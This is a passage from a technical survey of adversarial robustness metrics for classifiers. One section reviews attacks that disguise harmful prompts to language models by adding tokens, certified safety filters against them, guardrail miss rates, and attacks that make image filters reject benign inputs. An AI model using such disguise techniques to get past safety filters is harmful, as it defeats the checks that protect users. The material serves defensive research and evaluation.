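For the tree, the bounds are 4/8 and 6/8, and the actual rate of 5/8 lies between them. A classifier whose accuracy and stability rate are both 6/8 can reach either bound. If the two wrong instances are also the two unstable ones, the other six are robust. If no instance is both wrong and unstable, only four are robust. A constant classifier has s = 1, so both bounds and the robustness rate equal its accuracy a.

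The lower bound is loose because it subtracts instances that are both wrong and unstable twice. Adding their share w back once gives an exact formula:

r = a + s − 1 + w.

For the tree, w is 1/8, from (10.5,6), and 6/8 + 6/8 − 1 + 1/8 = 5/8.

Some researchers report stability separately from accuracy. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), on networks that assign a class to every part of an image, does this to describe how little a network's predictions change, whether or not they are right. When accuracy and stability are both shares of the same instances, the bounds give a range for the robustness rate. If both are 90%, the rate can be anywhere from 80% to 90%, and if both are 60%, it can be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

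### Splitting the robust error

The robust error is the share of instances on which a classifier is not robust, or 1 − r. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split it into two parts. A classifier can fail to be robust on x in only two ways:

- It is wrong on x, so it fails without an attack. The share of these instances is the ordinary error, 1 − a.
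- It is correct on x but wrong on some altered version. These are the correct but unstable instances.

No instance belongs to both groups, so

robust error = ordinary error + share of instances that are correct but unstable.

For the tree this is 3/8 = 2/8 + 1/8, and for a constant classifier it is 4/8 = 4/8 + 0. Zhang and colleagues call the share of instances that are correctly classified but unstable the boundary error, because these instances lie close to the decision boundary. They state the result for two classes, a distance limit and probabilities over a whole distribution, but the argument also holds for any attacker model, any number of classes and a finite test set.

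The ordinary error doesn't depend on the attacker, so a stronger attacker can raise the robust error only by raising the boundary error.

Tao and colleagues write the boundary error as a product. If e is the ordinary error and v is the share of correct instances that are unstable, then

robust error = e + (1 − e) × v.

The tree is unstable on one of its six correct instances, so the formula gives 2/8 + 6/8 × 1/6 = 3/8.

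Malware researchers often report v under the name "attack success rate". *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) defines it as the share of correctly detected malware that an attacker can get past the detector, which separates the effect of the attack from the detector's ordinary misses. Used alone, it can rank detectors in the wrong order. Suppose one detector catches 50% of malware and no attack succeeds against it, while another catches 90% and attacks succeed on a fifth of the malware it catches. The first has the lower attack success rate (0% against 20%), but it is robust on only 50% of all the malware, while the second is robust on 72%.

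The paper also points out that each detector catches different malware, so attack success rates for different detectors are measured on different sets of files. Its solution is to attack only files that every detector in the comparison catches. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves mostly malware that is easy to recognise, because the weakest detector largely determines which files remain.

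### Training against each part

The two definitions of robustness correspond to two ways of training a neural network. In standard adversarial training, the algorithm looks for a damaging change to each training image and then trains the network to give the altered image the original image's true label. This follows the single condition g(z) = y for every z in A(x).

Zhang and colleagues based their method, TRADES, on the split. It penalises errors on original images and, separately, any difference between the predictions for an original image and an altered version of it. The second penalty doesn't use the true label, so it is a penalty for instability, and a network with a constant output would avoid it. A weight balances the two penalties. They motivate this balance with an artificial distribution on which a constant classifier has a lower robust error than the most accurate classifier.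 An entry built on TRADES came first among about 2,000 submissions to a 2018 competition on attacking and defending image classifiers.

Tao and colleagues tested networks of the same design under standard training, adversarial training and TRADES. The attacker, or the false friend, could change each colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Their accuracy figures on unaltered, attacked and "helped" images give the following split, in percent of test images:

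| | Standard training | Adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, and the attack failed | 0.00 | 51.98 | 53.32 |
| Correct, but the attack succeeded | 94.38 | 32.10 | 27.73 |
| Wrong, but a change corrected it | 5.62 | 12.84 | 14.12 |
| Wrong, and no change found corrected it | 0.00 | 3.08 | 4.83 |

The network with standard training was very accurate but had almost no stable predictions, correct or incorrect. Adversarial training raised robustness to about 52% and lowered accuracy by about 10 points.

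As its design suggests, TRADES reduced the correct but unstable share by 4.37 points compared with adversarial training, but it also raised the ordinary error by 3.03 points. Robustness therefore improved by only 1.34 points. Errors also remained easy to hide, since a false friend could correct 81% of them after adversarial training and 75% after TRADES.

*Robust Alignment* (2026) divides training inputs in a similar way. It defines separate training objectives for misclassified inputs, correctly classified inputs that a reduced version of the attack already pushes across the boundary, and the remaining correctly classified inputs.

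### Astuteness

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri use "robustness" for stability alone and call the combination of stability and a correct prediction "astuteness". The astuteness of a classifier at radius r is the probability that it correctly classifies a random instance from the data distribution and that the instance's robustness radius (the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction) is at least r.

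Astuteness is therefore the robustness rate for an attacker with a distance limit, measured over the whole distribution instead of a test set. The only other difference arises when the nearest input with a different prediction is at exactly the distance r. For example, the nearest such input to (8,6) is (8,5), at a distance of 1. The tree's robustness radius at (8,6) is 1, which satisfies the condition for r = 1, but an attacker who can move a distance of 1 succeeds.

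A classifier's accuracy can be much higher than its astuteness. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri study the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training instance. In a region where 90% of instances have label 1 and 10% have label 0, at random, the classifier is right when a new instance has the same label as its nearest neighbour. As the training set grows, its accuracy there approaches 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. But training instances with both labels also appear ever closer to every point, so the robustness radius shrinks towards zero, and astuteness at any fixed radius approaches 0. Taking a vote among many neighbours avoids this, provided their number grows fast enough with the training set.

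Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri note that astuteness, unlike accuracy, cannot be measured directly. Measuring accuracy takes one prediction per test instance, but measuring astuteness also requires a proof that no input within the radius around it has a different prediction. In their experiments, they approximate astuteness by resistance to known attacks.

### Reading a current benchmark

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that reports the accuracy of image classifiers with and without AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attack methods. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyses all 186 defended models on the leaderboard, the newest of which date from 2024. For the most robust model in each category, the published figures give the following split, in percent of test images. Tao and colleagues also used the limit of 8/255. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

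| Images and attacker | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Wrong without an attack | Correct, but the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ up to 8/255 | 93.6 | 75.28 | 6.4 | 18.32 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 up to 0.5 | 95.51 | 87.28 | 4.49 | 8.23 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ up to 8/255 | 75.13 | 44.78 | 24.87 | 30.35 |
| ImageNet, L∞ up to 4/255 | 78.80 | 62.12 | 21.20 | 16.68 |

In the first row, the robust error is 24.72%, and about three quarters of it comes from images that the model classifies correctly without an attack. On ImageNet, more than half of the robust error comes from images that the model misclassifies even without an attack. If the ImageNet model were perfectly stable but made the same predictions on unaltered images, it would still misclassify 21.2% of them.

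Bunzel's main concern is the ordinary error. He thinks papers on defences play it down by not comparing it with that of undefended models. On CIFAR-10, the best undefended model has an ordinary error of 0.5%, compared with 6.4% for the most robust model. On ImageNet, the figures are 9% and 21.2%. Some of the difference is due to the models' designs and not to the defence. The defended ImageNet models are on average 17.9 points less accurate than the best undefended model and 8.5 points less accurate than an undefended model of the same design.

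The leaderboard doesn't list stability rates, but we can bound them using its accuracy figures. Attacks overturned the first model's correct predictions on 18.32% of images, so its stability rate is at most 81.68%. If AutoAttack missed no successful attacks, the rate is at least 75.28%, and the exact value depends on how many of the 6.4% of images the model misclassifies have stable predictions.

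Models with nearly the same accuracy can differ a lot in how many of their correct predictions are stable. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for several RobustBench models on the same 1,000 ImageNet images. One model's accuracy falls from 75.3% to 38.8% under AutoAttack, so its predictions are correct but unstable on 36.5% of the images. Another's falls from 75.0% to 53.6%, which makes that share 21.4%.

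The same tests show why accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on the robustness rate. These models appeared 2 to 6 points more robust under a single attack method with 100 steps than under AutoAttack. An attack stronger than AutoAttack might lower the figures further.

A certificate, by contrast, can underestimate robustness, because a model may be robust on an instance even if no one can prove it. *LiST* (2026) gives the inequality certified robust accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack, for the same model and attacker.

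*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports certified results for a network with 92.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The paper calls a classifier "locally robust" when it is merely stable, but its certified robust accuracy counts only correct predictions. Against an attacker with an L2 limit of 36/255, or about 0.14, it certifies 81.7% of the images. The network misclassifies another 7.3% and classifies the remaining 11.0% correctly but without a certificate, though some of these may well be robust.

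The certified figure of 81.7% is higher than the 75.28% in the first row of the table, but it is for a far weaker attacker. Changing every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it an L2 distance of about 1.74, which is 12 times the limit in the certificate. When Hu and colleagues raise the limit to 108/255, or about 0.42, the certified share drops to 55.8%. The ordinary error stays at 7.3%, and the share that is correct but uncertified grows to 36.9%.

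## When a constant classifier still scores well on robustness

A constant classifier is robust on only one class. But the robustness rate is an average over instances, so a constant classifier can score higher than one that makes no errors on unaltered inputs.

### Stripes as wide as the attacker's reach

Zhang and colleagues, who designed TRADES, give an example with a single feature that is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The attacker can change its value by up to ε. The interval consists of stripes of width ε whose true labels alternate between −1 and +1. If ε = 0.1, there are ten stripes, and the first, from 0 to 0.1, has label −1.

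A classifier that gives every instance its true label is not stable at any of them, because the attacker can always move x into a stripe with the opposite label. At x = 0.23, for example, the classifier correctly predicts −1, but the attacker can move x to any value from 0.13 to 0.33, which includes parts of the +1 stripes on both sides.

| | Ordinary error | Correct but unstable | Robust error |
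|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect classifier | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always +1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

No classifier has a robust error below 1/2 here. We can pair each x in the first stripe with x + 0.1 in the second. The attacker can turn x into x + 0.1, so a classifier that is robust on x must give both points the true label of x, which is wrong for x + 0.1. So it is robust on at most one point in each pair. Pairing the third stripe with the fourth, and so on, covers the whole interval.

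The constant classifier outscores the perfect one only because the attacker's reach, ε, is large relative to the stripes' width. If the ten stripes stay the same and ε shrinks to 0.05 or less, the perfect classifier is unstable only within ε of the nine edges between stripes, so its robustness rate is 1 − 18ε.

| ε | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect classifier | 82% | 64% | 46% | 10% | 0% |
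| Always +1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The constant classifier overtakes the perfect one at an ε of about 0.028, a little over a quarter of a stripe.

### Why more weight on stability favours a constant

TRADES trains a network to produce a score f(x), whose sign is the prediction. For two classes, it minimises the average of

φ(f(x)y) + max φ(f(x)f(z)/λ),

where the maximum is over all z in A(x), and φ is a penalty that is large for negative numbers and small for positive ones. The first term is the penalty for errors and the second is the penalty for instability, with a weight of 1/λ.

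When λ is very large, f(x)f(z)/λ is close to zero for every classifier, so the second term hardly varies and only accuracy matters. When λ is very small, any disagreement between f(x) and f(z) produces an enormous penalty, which only a classifier with no disagreements avoids. Zhang and colleagues note that in the striped example, the solution tends to the perfect classifier when λ is very large and to "always +1" when it is very small.

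Suppose the objective is to minimize the error rate plus β times the share of unstable instances. The perfect classifier scores β and the constant one scores 1/2. No classifier scores lower than both, because if it gives the two instances in a pair the same class, it misclassifies one of them, and if it gives them different classes, it is unstable on both. The optimum therefore switches from the perfect classifier to the constant one once β exceeds 1/2.

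Zhang and colleagues found a much smaller drift of this kind on real images. They varied 1/λ on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The figures are percentages of test images.

| 1/λ | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 under attack | MNIST accuracy | MNIST under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | 99.41 | 91.09 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 99.28 | 94.75 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 | 99.24 | 95.57 |
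| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 99.16 | 95.65 |

A constant classifier would get 10% on CIFAR-10, so none of these networks is close to constant. But the trade-off between accuracy and robustness gets worse as the weight grows. When the weight rose from 3 to 5, the CIFAR-10 network lost 2.1 points of clean accuracy and gained about 1 point under attack. On MNIST, clean accuracy hardly changed.

### How far apart real classes are

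In the striped example, the attacker can turn any instance into a genuine instance of the other class. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues checked whether an attacker could do this in four image collections in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). They measured the L∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. A classifier can be robust on every instance if these distances all exceed 2ε, as Leino and colleagues showed for finite sets.

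| | Usual ε | 2ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The SVHN figure for training images leaves out three of the 73,257 images because they were either duplicates with conflicting labels or very noisy. Restricted ImageNet had a handful of similar cases.

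Yang and colleagues also prove that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on a whole distribution if any two possible instances of different classes are at least 2r apart. Their classifier assigns each input to the class that has the closest possible instance. An instance changed by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so the prediction stays correct. They conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness isn't inherent in such data, and they attribute the losses seen in practice to training methods. The networks they trained for robustness did much better on training images than on test images.

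This classifier requires the locations of all possible instances of a class, but a training set contains only some of them. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be far from every other class and even further from the known examples of its own. Copying the label of the nearest known example then gives the wrong answer.

Separation is also less common outside image benchmarks. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) measured it on 13 datasets. Eight had separated classes, and three more did after up to 17% of their instances were removed, but some of the gaps may be tiny, since the test accepted any r of at least 0.00001. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, do not expect separation in most real datasets. Their defence deletes the fewest training instances needed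 to leave those with different labels at least 2r apart, then trains on the rest. On a large sample from the striped example, with r = 0.1, deleting every −1 instance achieves this with about as few deletions as possible, and training on the single remaining label produces a constant classifier.

### Limits from overlapping classes

If the same input can belong to two classes, every classifier sometimes misclassifies it. The Bayes error is the lowest error that any classifier can achieve on a distribution. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) uses it to derive an upper limit on robustness.

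They treat robustness as extending each instance's label to everything in A(x), which blurs the classes into one another, and prove that this blurring can never lower the Bayes error. In the striped example with ε = 0.1, the range from x − 0.1 to x + 0.1 contains equal lengths of both labels, except near the two ends. After blurring, almost every input is equally likely to have either label, so the Bayes error rises from 0 to about 1/2.

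Zhang and Sun put the limit on certified robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 at 67.49% under L∞ perturbations. The best method in 2023 had reached 62.84%. Hu and colleagues certified 81.7% in 2026, but for L2 perturbations, so their result doesn't refute the limit.

The measured distances imply that some classifier is robust on every CIFAR-10 training image, so the limit can only apply to new images from the same source. Zhang and Sun had to estimate how these are distributed, so they fitted a smooth density to the known images of each class. Smoothing assigns some probability to the space between known images, where there is no data to check it against. With 3,072 features, much of the estimated overlap between classes may come from the smoothing, so 67.49% is better read as an estimate than as a proven limit.

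There is some real overlap between classes. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) cites a project in which human annotators gave uncertain labels to more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images it covered. But a photograph that could show a cat or a dog also limits ordinary accuracy, so this uncertainty doesn't by itself explain why stability should reduce accuracy further.

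Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, attribute the trade-off to using one ε for all instances. A limit that is too large where classes are close may be needlessly small where they are far apart. They let the required region around each instance extend about halfway to the nearest instance of another class. In the striped example, the region around 0.23 runs from 0.215 to 0.265, and the perfect classifier is stable on it. This removes the trade-off by changing the requirement, but it does not stop an attacker who can move 0.23 to 0.33.

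### When one class is much more common

A constant classifier can also score well on data whose classes are far apart, if most instances belong to one class. Suppose a test set has 950 benign files and 50 malicious ones. "Always benign" is robust on all 950 benign files, so its robustness rate is 95%, and it catches no malware. Compare it with a detector that is robust on 92% of the benign files and 80% of the malicious ones:

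| | Robust on benign files | Robust on malicious files | Robustness rate | Average of the two class rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always benign | 950 of 950 | 0 of 50 | 95.0% | 50% |
| Detector | 874 of 950 | 40 of 50 | 91.4% | 86% |

The useless classifier ranks first by overall rate. No detector that is robust on fewer than 900 of the benign files can beat it, even if that detector is robust on every malware file. Reporting a rate for each class exposes the problem, because a constant classifier always gets 100% on one class and 0% on the rest. Class rates also stay meaningful when malware is rarer in use than in the test set, whereas the overall rate changes with the proportion of malware.

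For the eight instances in the running example, the tree is robust on 3 of the 4 with label +1 and 2 of the 4 with label −1. The constant classifier "always +1" is robust on all 4 with label +1 and none of the 4 with label −1.

### Attackers who alter only malicious inputs

Malware writers want their programs to look benign, but few people want a benign program to look malicious. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) uses this asymmetry and certifies only one "sensitive" class, such as malware or spam. In terms of the attacker model, A(x) contains altered versions of x when x is malicious, and A(x) = {x} when x is benign.

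Attackers don't modify benign files, so robustness on those files is just ordinary accuracy, and attacks affect only the results on malicious files. A classifier that labels every file malicious is robust on all of them, and a developer who reported only the robustness rate on malware would rank it above any real detector. The developer would also need to report the false alarm rate, the share of benign files that the classifier flags, which is 100% for this classifier.

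Robustness is easier to prove when only one class needs a certificate. Pfrommer and colleagues use networks whose score is a convex function of the input's features. A convex function never falls below its tangent, so the slope at a given point limits how fast the score can drop. For example, a detector with one feature z might flag inputs for which z² − 1 is positive. At z = 3 the score is 8 and the slope is 6, so the score stays positive for any change smaller than 8/6, or about 1.33. The true distance to the boundary is 2, so the certified distance is valid but smaller than it could be. The tangent gives no such guarantee for unflagged inputs, because a convex score can rise faster than its tangent.

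### Monotone detectors

The Android detector by Herzog and colleagues is monotone: adding features to an app never lowers its malware score. An attacker who can only add features therefore can't hide malware that the detector already catches, so its robustness rate on malware equals its ordinary detection rate. Anyone can measure that rate on a labelled test set without running an attack. Both constant classifiers are also monotone, so monotonicity alone is no evidence that a detector is useful.

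A general construction makes any detector monotone. The new detector flags x if the original flags x or any version of x with some features removed. If an attacker adds features to a flagged x to get z, the new detector also flags z, because every reduced version of x is also a reduced version of z. The new detector flags everything the original did and possibly more, so the detection rate can't fall, but the false alarm rate may rise.

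### Certified safety filters for language models

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, apply much the same construction to text. Their filter decides whether a request to a language model is harmful, and the attacker tries to disguise a harmful request by adding up to d tokens (words or pieces of words). If the additions come at the end, the method works as follows:

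1. Run an ordinary safety filter on the whole prompt.
2. Remove the last token and run the filter again, then remove the last two, and so on up to d.
3. Flag the prompt if the filter flagged any of these versions.

If the filter flags the original harmful request, the method also flags every disguised version, because one of the shortened texts is the original request. So the certified detection rate is at least the filter's detection rate on unaltered harmful prompts. The certified rate was 92% with the language model Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a smaller model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task. For d = 20, the false alarm rate on unaltered safe prompts was about 3% with Llama 2 and about 2% with DistilBERT.

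A filter that flags everything would have a certified rate of 100% for any d. The certified rate is the same for every d, so it doesn't reflect the longer running time and additional false alarms that come with protecting against longer additions. Suppose the filter wrongly flagged each version of a safe prompt with probability 0.1%, independently. With 21 versions to check, the false alarm rate would be about 2%. If the attacker could insert a block of up to 12 tokens anywhere, a 50-token prompt would have 535 versions, and the rate would be 41%. Real errors are far from independent, and DistilBERT still passed 98.3% of safe prompts when the block could have up to 30 tokens. Llama 2 did worse as the number of versions grew, and Kumar and colleagues tested it only with blocks of up to 12 tokens.

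Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, certify detectors that repeatedly replace random tokens in the prompt and average the verdicts. In one version, the replacements can produce any text of the same length. A perfect "harmful" average on a single prompt certifies it against any number of token replacements, but this requires the underlying detector to flag every text of that length, which makes it a constant classifier at that length.

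A certificate for harmful prompts can also cover too many changes. Chen and colleagues consider a request that is harmful only because it combines an action with a target. Changing two tokens can remove both and make the request harmless, but a detector certified for two changes must still flag it.

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, tested three detectors that they had trained themselves. They examined the last internal representation that a detector computes before its final score, rather than altering text. They enclosed the representations of 10,000 known harmful prompts in box-shaped regions and checked whether every point in those regions scored above the threshold. In every configuration, some points scored below it. Some of the harmful prompts inside the regions also scored below the threshold, so the failures were not just a result of drawing the regions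 too large.

They then fitted bell-shaped distributions to the harmful representations and computed the share of each distribution above each of two thresholds, one that balances the two kinds of error and one low enough to catch all 100 harmful test prompts. The false alarm rates below follow from their published precision and recall on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts.

| Detector and threshold | Harmful prompts caught | Benign prompts flagged | Share of the harmful distribution certified |
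|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, balanced | 86% | 6% | 55% |
| BERT, low | 100% | 59% | 100% |
| GPT-2, balanced | 85% | 25% | 90% |
| GPT-2, low | 100% | 83% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both | 100% | 3% | 80% |

BERT with the low threshold is the best detector by the last column alone, but it flags 59% of benign prompts. All three detectors always give scores above 0, so a threshold of 0 would have flagged every prompt and certified every region for each detector.

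Ordinary tests of safety filters need to report both the share of harmful prompts missed and the share of benign prompts blocked, for the same reason. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the LlamaGuard filters blocked almost no benign prompts but missed 78% to 96% of harmful ones. Granite-3.2-5B missed 51% of harmful prompts and blocked 34% of benign ones.

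Kumar and colleagues certify only harmful prompts because they think users are unlikely to try to make their own safe prompts look harmful. But someone other than the user may alter the input. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) studies attacks that make filters reject harmless images. With changes of at most 8/255, one existing method made Llama-Guard-3-Vision reject more than half of the benign images, even when the accompanying question had not been used to craft the attack. Against such an attacker, A(x) must also include altered versions of safe inputs, and a false alarm rate measured on unaltered ones is too optimistic.

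## Which label the altered input should be compared with

Robustness requires the prediction on every altered version of an instance to match the true label of the original. This is reasonable if the attack doesn't change the true label. For example, malware with 20 extra imports is still malware. But changing a few pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5. A classifier that still predicts 3 is then wrong, even though it counts as robust.

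### Three tests for a successful attack

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions in the literature by the label with which they compare the prediction on the altered input. Write t(z) for the true label of any input z, so that y = t(x). There are then three tests for whether an altered input z in A(x) is a successful attack:

| Test | The attack succeeds if | True labels needed |
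|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | g(z) ≠ g(x) | none |
| Corrupted instance | g(z) ≠ t(x) | that of x |
| Error region | g(z) ≠ t(z) | that of every z in A(x) |

A classifier is stable on x if no attack succeeds under the prediction-change test, and robust on x if none succeeds under the corrupted-instance test. Under the error-region test, the attacker tries to move x into the error region, which is the set of all inputs the classifier gets wrong.

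The three tests agree under two assumptions:

- Initial correctness: the original prediction is right, so g(x) = t(x).
- Truth proximity: the attacker's changes don't alter the truth, so t(z) = t(x) for every z in A(x).

The first two tests in the table are equivalent under initial correctness, and the last two are equivalent under truth proximity. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, argue that both assumptions nearly hold for accurate classifiers and small changes, so the choice of test usually matters little in practice. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, also say that the definitions coincide in natural settings such as image classification, but note that an attack on a corrupted instance can succeed without causing a misclassification.

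Without truth proximity, the three tests can disagree, as they do for the altered digit, whose correct label has changed from 3 to 5. If the classifier still predicts 3, the attack succeeds only under the error-region test. If the classifier switches to 5, the attack succeeds only under the other two tests.

### A learned rule that is almost constant

Diochnos and colleagues compare the tests on conjunctions, which are rules that output "yes" if every bit on a certain list is 1. Their formulas cover lists of any length. The inputs are random bit strings, and the attacker flips bits. Suppose the true answer is "yes" when bits 1 and 2 are both 1, but the learned rule outputs "yes" only when bits 1 to 20 are all 1.

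The learned rule outputs "yes" on one input in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The true answer is "yes" on a quarter of inputs, so the rule is wrong on almost exactly a quarter of them. The average number of flips an attacker needs depends on the test:

- Prediction change: about 10. The rule's output is almost always "no", and to change it the attacker has to turn every 0 among the 20 bits into a 1. On average there are 10 of them.
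- Corrupted instance: about 7.75. The quarter of inputs that the rule already gets wrong need no flips. They have 9 zeros on average, so they no longer contribute 9/4 = 2.25 to the average of 10.
- Error region: about 1. The attacker only has to set bits 1 and 2 to 1, which makes the true answer "yes" while the rule still outputs "no". This takes no flips for a quarter of inputs, one for half of them and two for the rest. If the other 18 bits all happen to be 1, the attacker must also set one of them to 0, so the number of flips is never more than 3.

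The next table gives the share of inputs on which an attacker with a limited number of flips succeeds.

| Flips allowed | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 0.002% | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.02% | 25% | almost 100% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 25% | 100% |
| 10 | 59% | 65% | 100% |

When an attacker can make three flips, the rule is stable on 99.87% of inputs and robust on 75%. Yet the attacker can turn any input into one that the rule misclassifies.

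The rule looks stable because it is nearly constant. Replacing it with "always no" would change only one prediction in a million. The constant rule would be stable on every input and robust on 75% of them, and an attacker would still need only one flip on average to reach an error.

Diochnos and colleagues also found this pattern in rules learned from data. Their inputs had 100 bits, and one of their algorithms, FIND-S, starts with a conjunction of all 100. It drops a bit whenever a "yes" training example has a 0 there. If the true rule has 20 bits or more, at most one random example in a million is a "yes". The training sets of 7,232 examples therefore almost never contained one, and FIND-S kept all 100 bits. Changing the learned rule's prediction took about 50 flips on average, whatever the true rule was. Getting to an input that the learned rule misclassified took about half as many flips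 as the true rule had bits, so about 10 for a true rule with 20 bits.

The learned rules in this experiment had an average error below 0.01% for true rules of 14 to 99 bits, so they classified almost every original input correctly. The tests disagreed because the attacker's flips changed the true label. With another algorithm, which builds conjunctions of at most 8 bits, all three measures gave similar results when the true rule had 20 bits or more, because an attacker can make a short learned rule output "yes" while the true answer is still "no".

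### Perfect classifiers that count as non-robust

*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) studies the last two tests under different names. The "ball" around x is the set of inputs that the attacker can reach by flipping up to a given number of bits. A classifier has no "constant in the ball" failure on x if it predicts t(x) for every input in the ball, and no "exact in the ball" failure if it predicts each input's own true label. The first condition is robustness, and the second rules out every attack under the error-region test.

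A classifier that is right about every input cannot have an exact-in-the-ball failure, but it can still be non-robust. Suppose again that the true answer is "yes" when bits 1 and 2 are both 1, and that the attacker can flip one bit. If both bits are 1, flipping either changes the true answer to "no". If exactly one is 1, flipping the other changes it to "yes". These cases make up three quarters of all inputs, and a perfect classifier is not robust on any of them. The table gives the share of inputs on which the attacker succeeds with one flip.

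| Classifier | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true rule | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| The learned rule with 20 bits | 0.002% | 25% | 75% |
| Always "no" | 0% | 25% | 75% |

The corrupted-instance test ranks the true rule last, and the error-region test ranks it first. Gourdeau (2023) proves in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* that the problem extends beyond two bits. If inputs are uniformly random, the true rule is any conjunction, and the attacker can flip one bit, "always no" is robust on more inputs than the true rule under the corrupted-instance test. Parity rules, whose answer depends on whether certain bits contain an odd or even number of ones, are an extreme case. Flipping any of those bits changes the true answer, so a perfect classifier is robust on no inputs, while a constant one is robust on half of them.

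The corrupted-instance test favours constant classifiers more as the attacker's reach grows. If the attacker can turn any input into any other, they can change the prediction of any non-constant classifier on every input, so the best classifier under this test always predicts the most common class. Under the error-region test, the true rule remains the best classifier however far the attacker can reach.

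The tests disagree in the same way on the striped interval, where a constant classifier was more robust than a perfect one. With stripes of width 0.1, moving x from 0.23 to 0.33 puts it in a stripe whose true label is +1. The perfect classifier predicts +1 there, which is an error under the corrupted-instance test but correct under the error-region test.

The right label for comparison depends on whether the attacker changes the thing being classified or only its description. A loan applicant who overstates her income is no more likely to repay, so her true label stays the same. If an honest applicant with that income has a different true label, no classifier that uses only the application form can label both applicants correctly. A classifier that is perfect on honest applications is then vulnerable to the false one, and the corrupted-instance test correctly counts the failure. If someone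 redraws a digit, the image itself has changed and the original label no longer applies.

### Labels that nobody has

The error-region test seems closest to what people mean by a mistake, and Diochnos and colleagues recommend it as the default. However, it requires the true label of every altered input, and a test set contains only the labels of the original instances. In the example tree, the attacker can move (12,7) to (12,8), and the tree predicts +1 for both. The test set gives +1 as the true label of (12,7), which is enough to show that the tree is robust there. But nobody has specified the true label of (12,8), so the error-region test can't be applied.

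Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, call the error-region definition "typically not measurable" for this reason and use the corrupted-instance definition instead. Diochnos and colleagues accept the other two tests as approximations when the true labels of altered inputs are unavailable, but want to keep the definition of an error separate from the method of estimating it.

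The same problem arises in proofs of robustness. To prove that g is robust on x under the corrupted-instance test, a verifier must show that g(z) equals one known label for every z in A(x), which requires only a description of g and A. To rule out attacks under the error-region test, it would also need a formal description of t. If people had such a description for malware or photographs, they could use it as the classifier. The error-region test also assumes that each input has a single true label. Gourdeau notes that the corrupted-instance test still works when identical inputs can have different labels, because it uses the label that came with the instance.

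More training data doesn't necessarily help. Gourdeau and colleagues give an example in which bits 1 and 2 are always equal in the data. The true label is a copy of one of them, but the learner can't tell which from any amount of training data. Copying either bit gives the correct label on every unaltered input. Once the attacker flips one of the two bits, though, the two rules disagree, and any classifier must contradict one of them. If each rule is equally likely to be the true one, the attacker succeeds on at least half the inputs on average.

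Even for conjunctions of uniformly random bits, the number of examples needed to avoid exact-in-the-ball failures grows at least in proportion to 2^ρ, where ρ is the number of bits the attacker can flip. Gourdeau shows that this growth remains exponential even if the learner can also ask for the true labels of inputs near its training examples. She gets better results with a much more powerful source of information, which either confirms that the classifier matches the truth throughout a region or supplies a counterexample. For many kinds of rules, the region must include everything within the attacker's reach, because learning is impossible in general with any smaller region.

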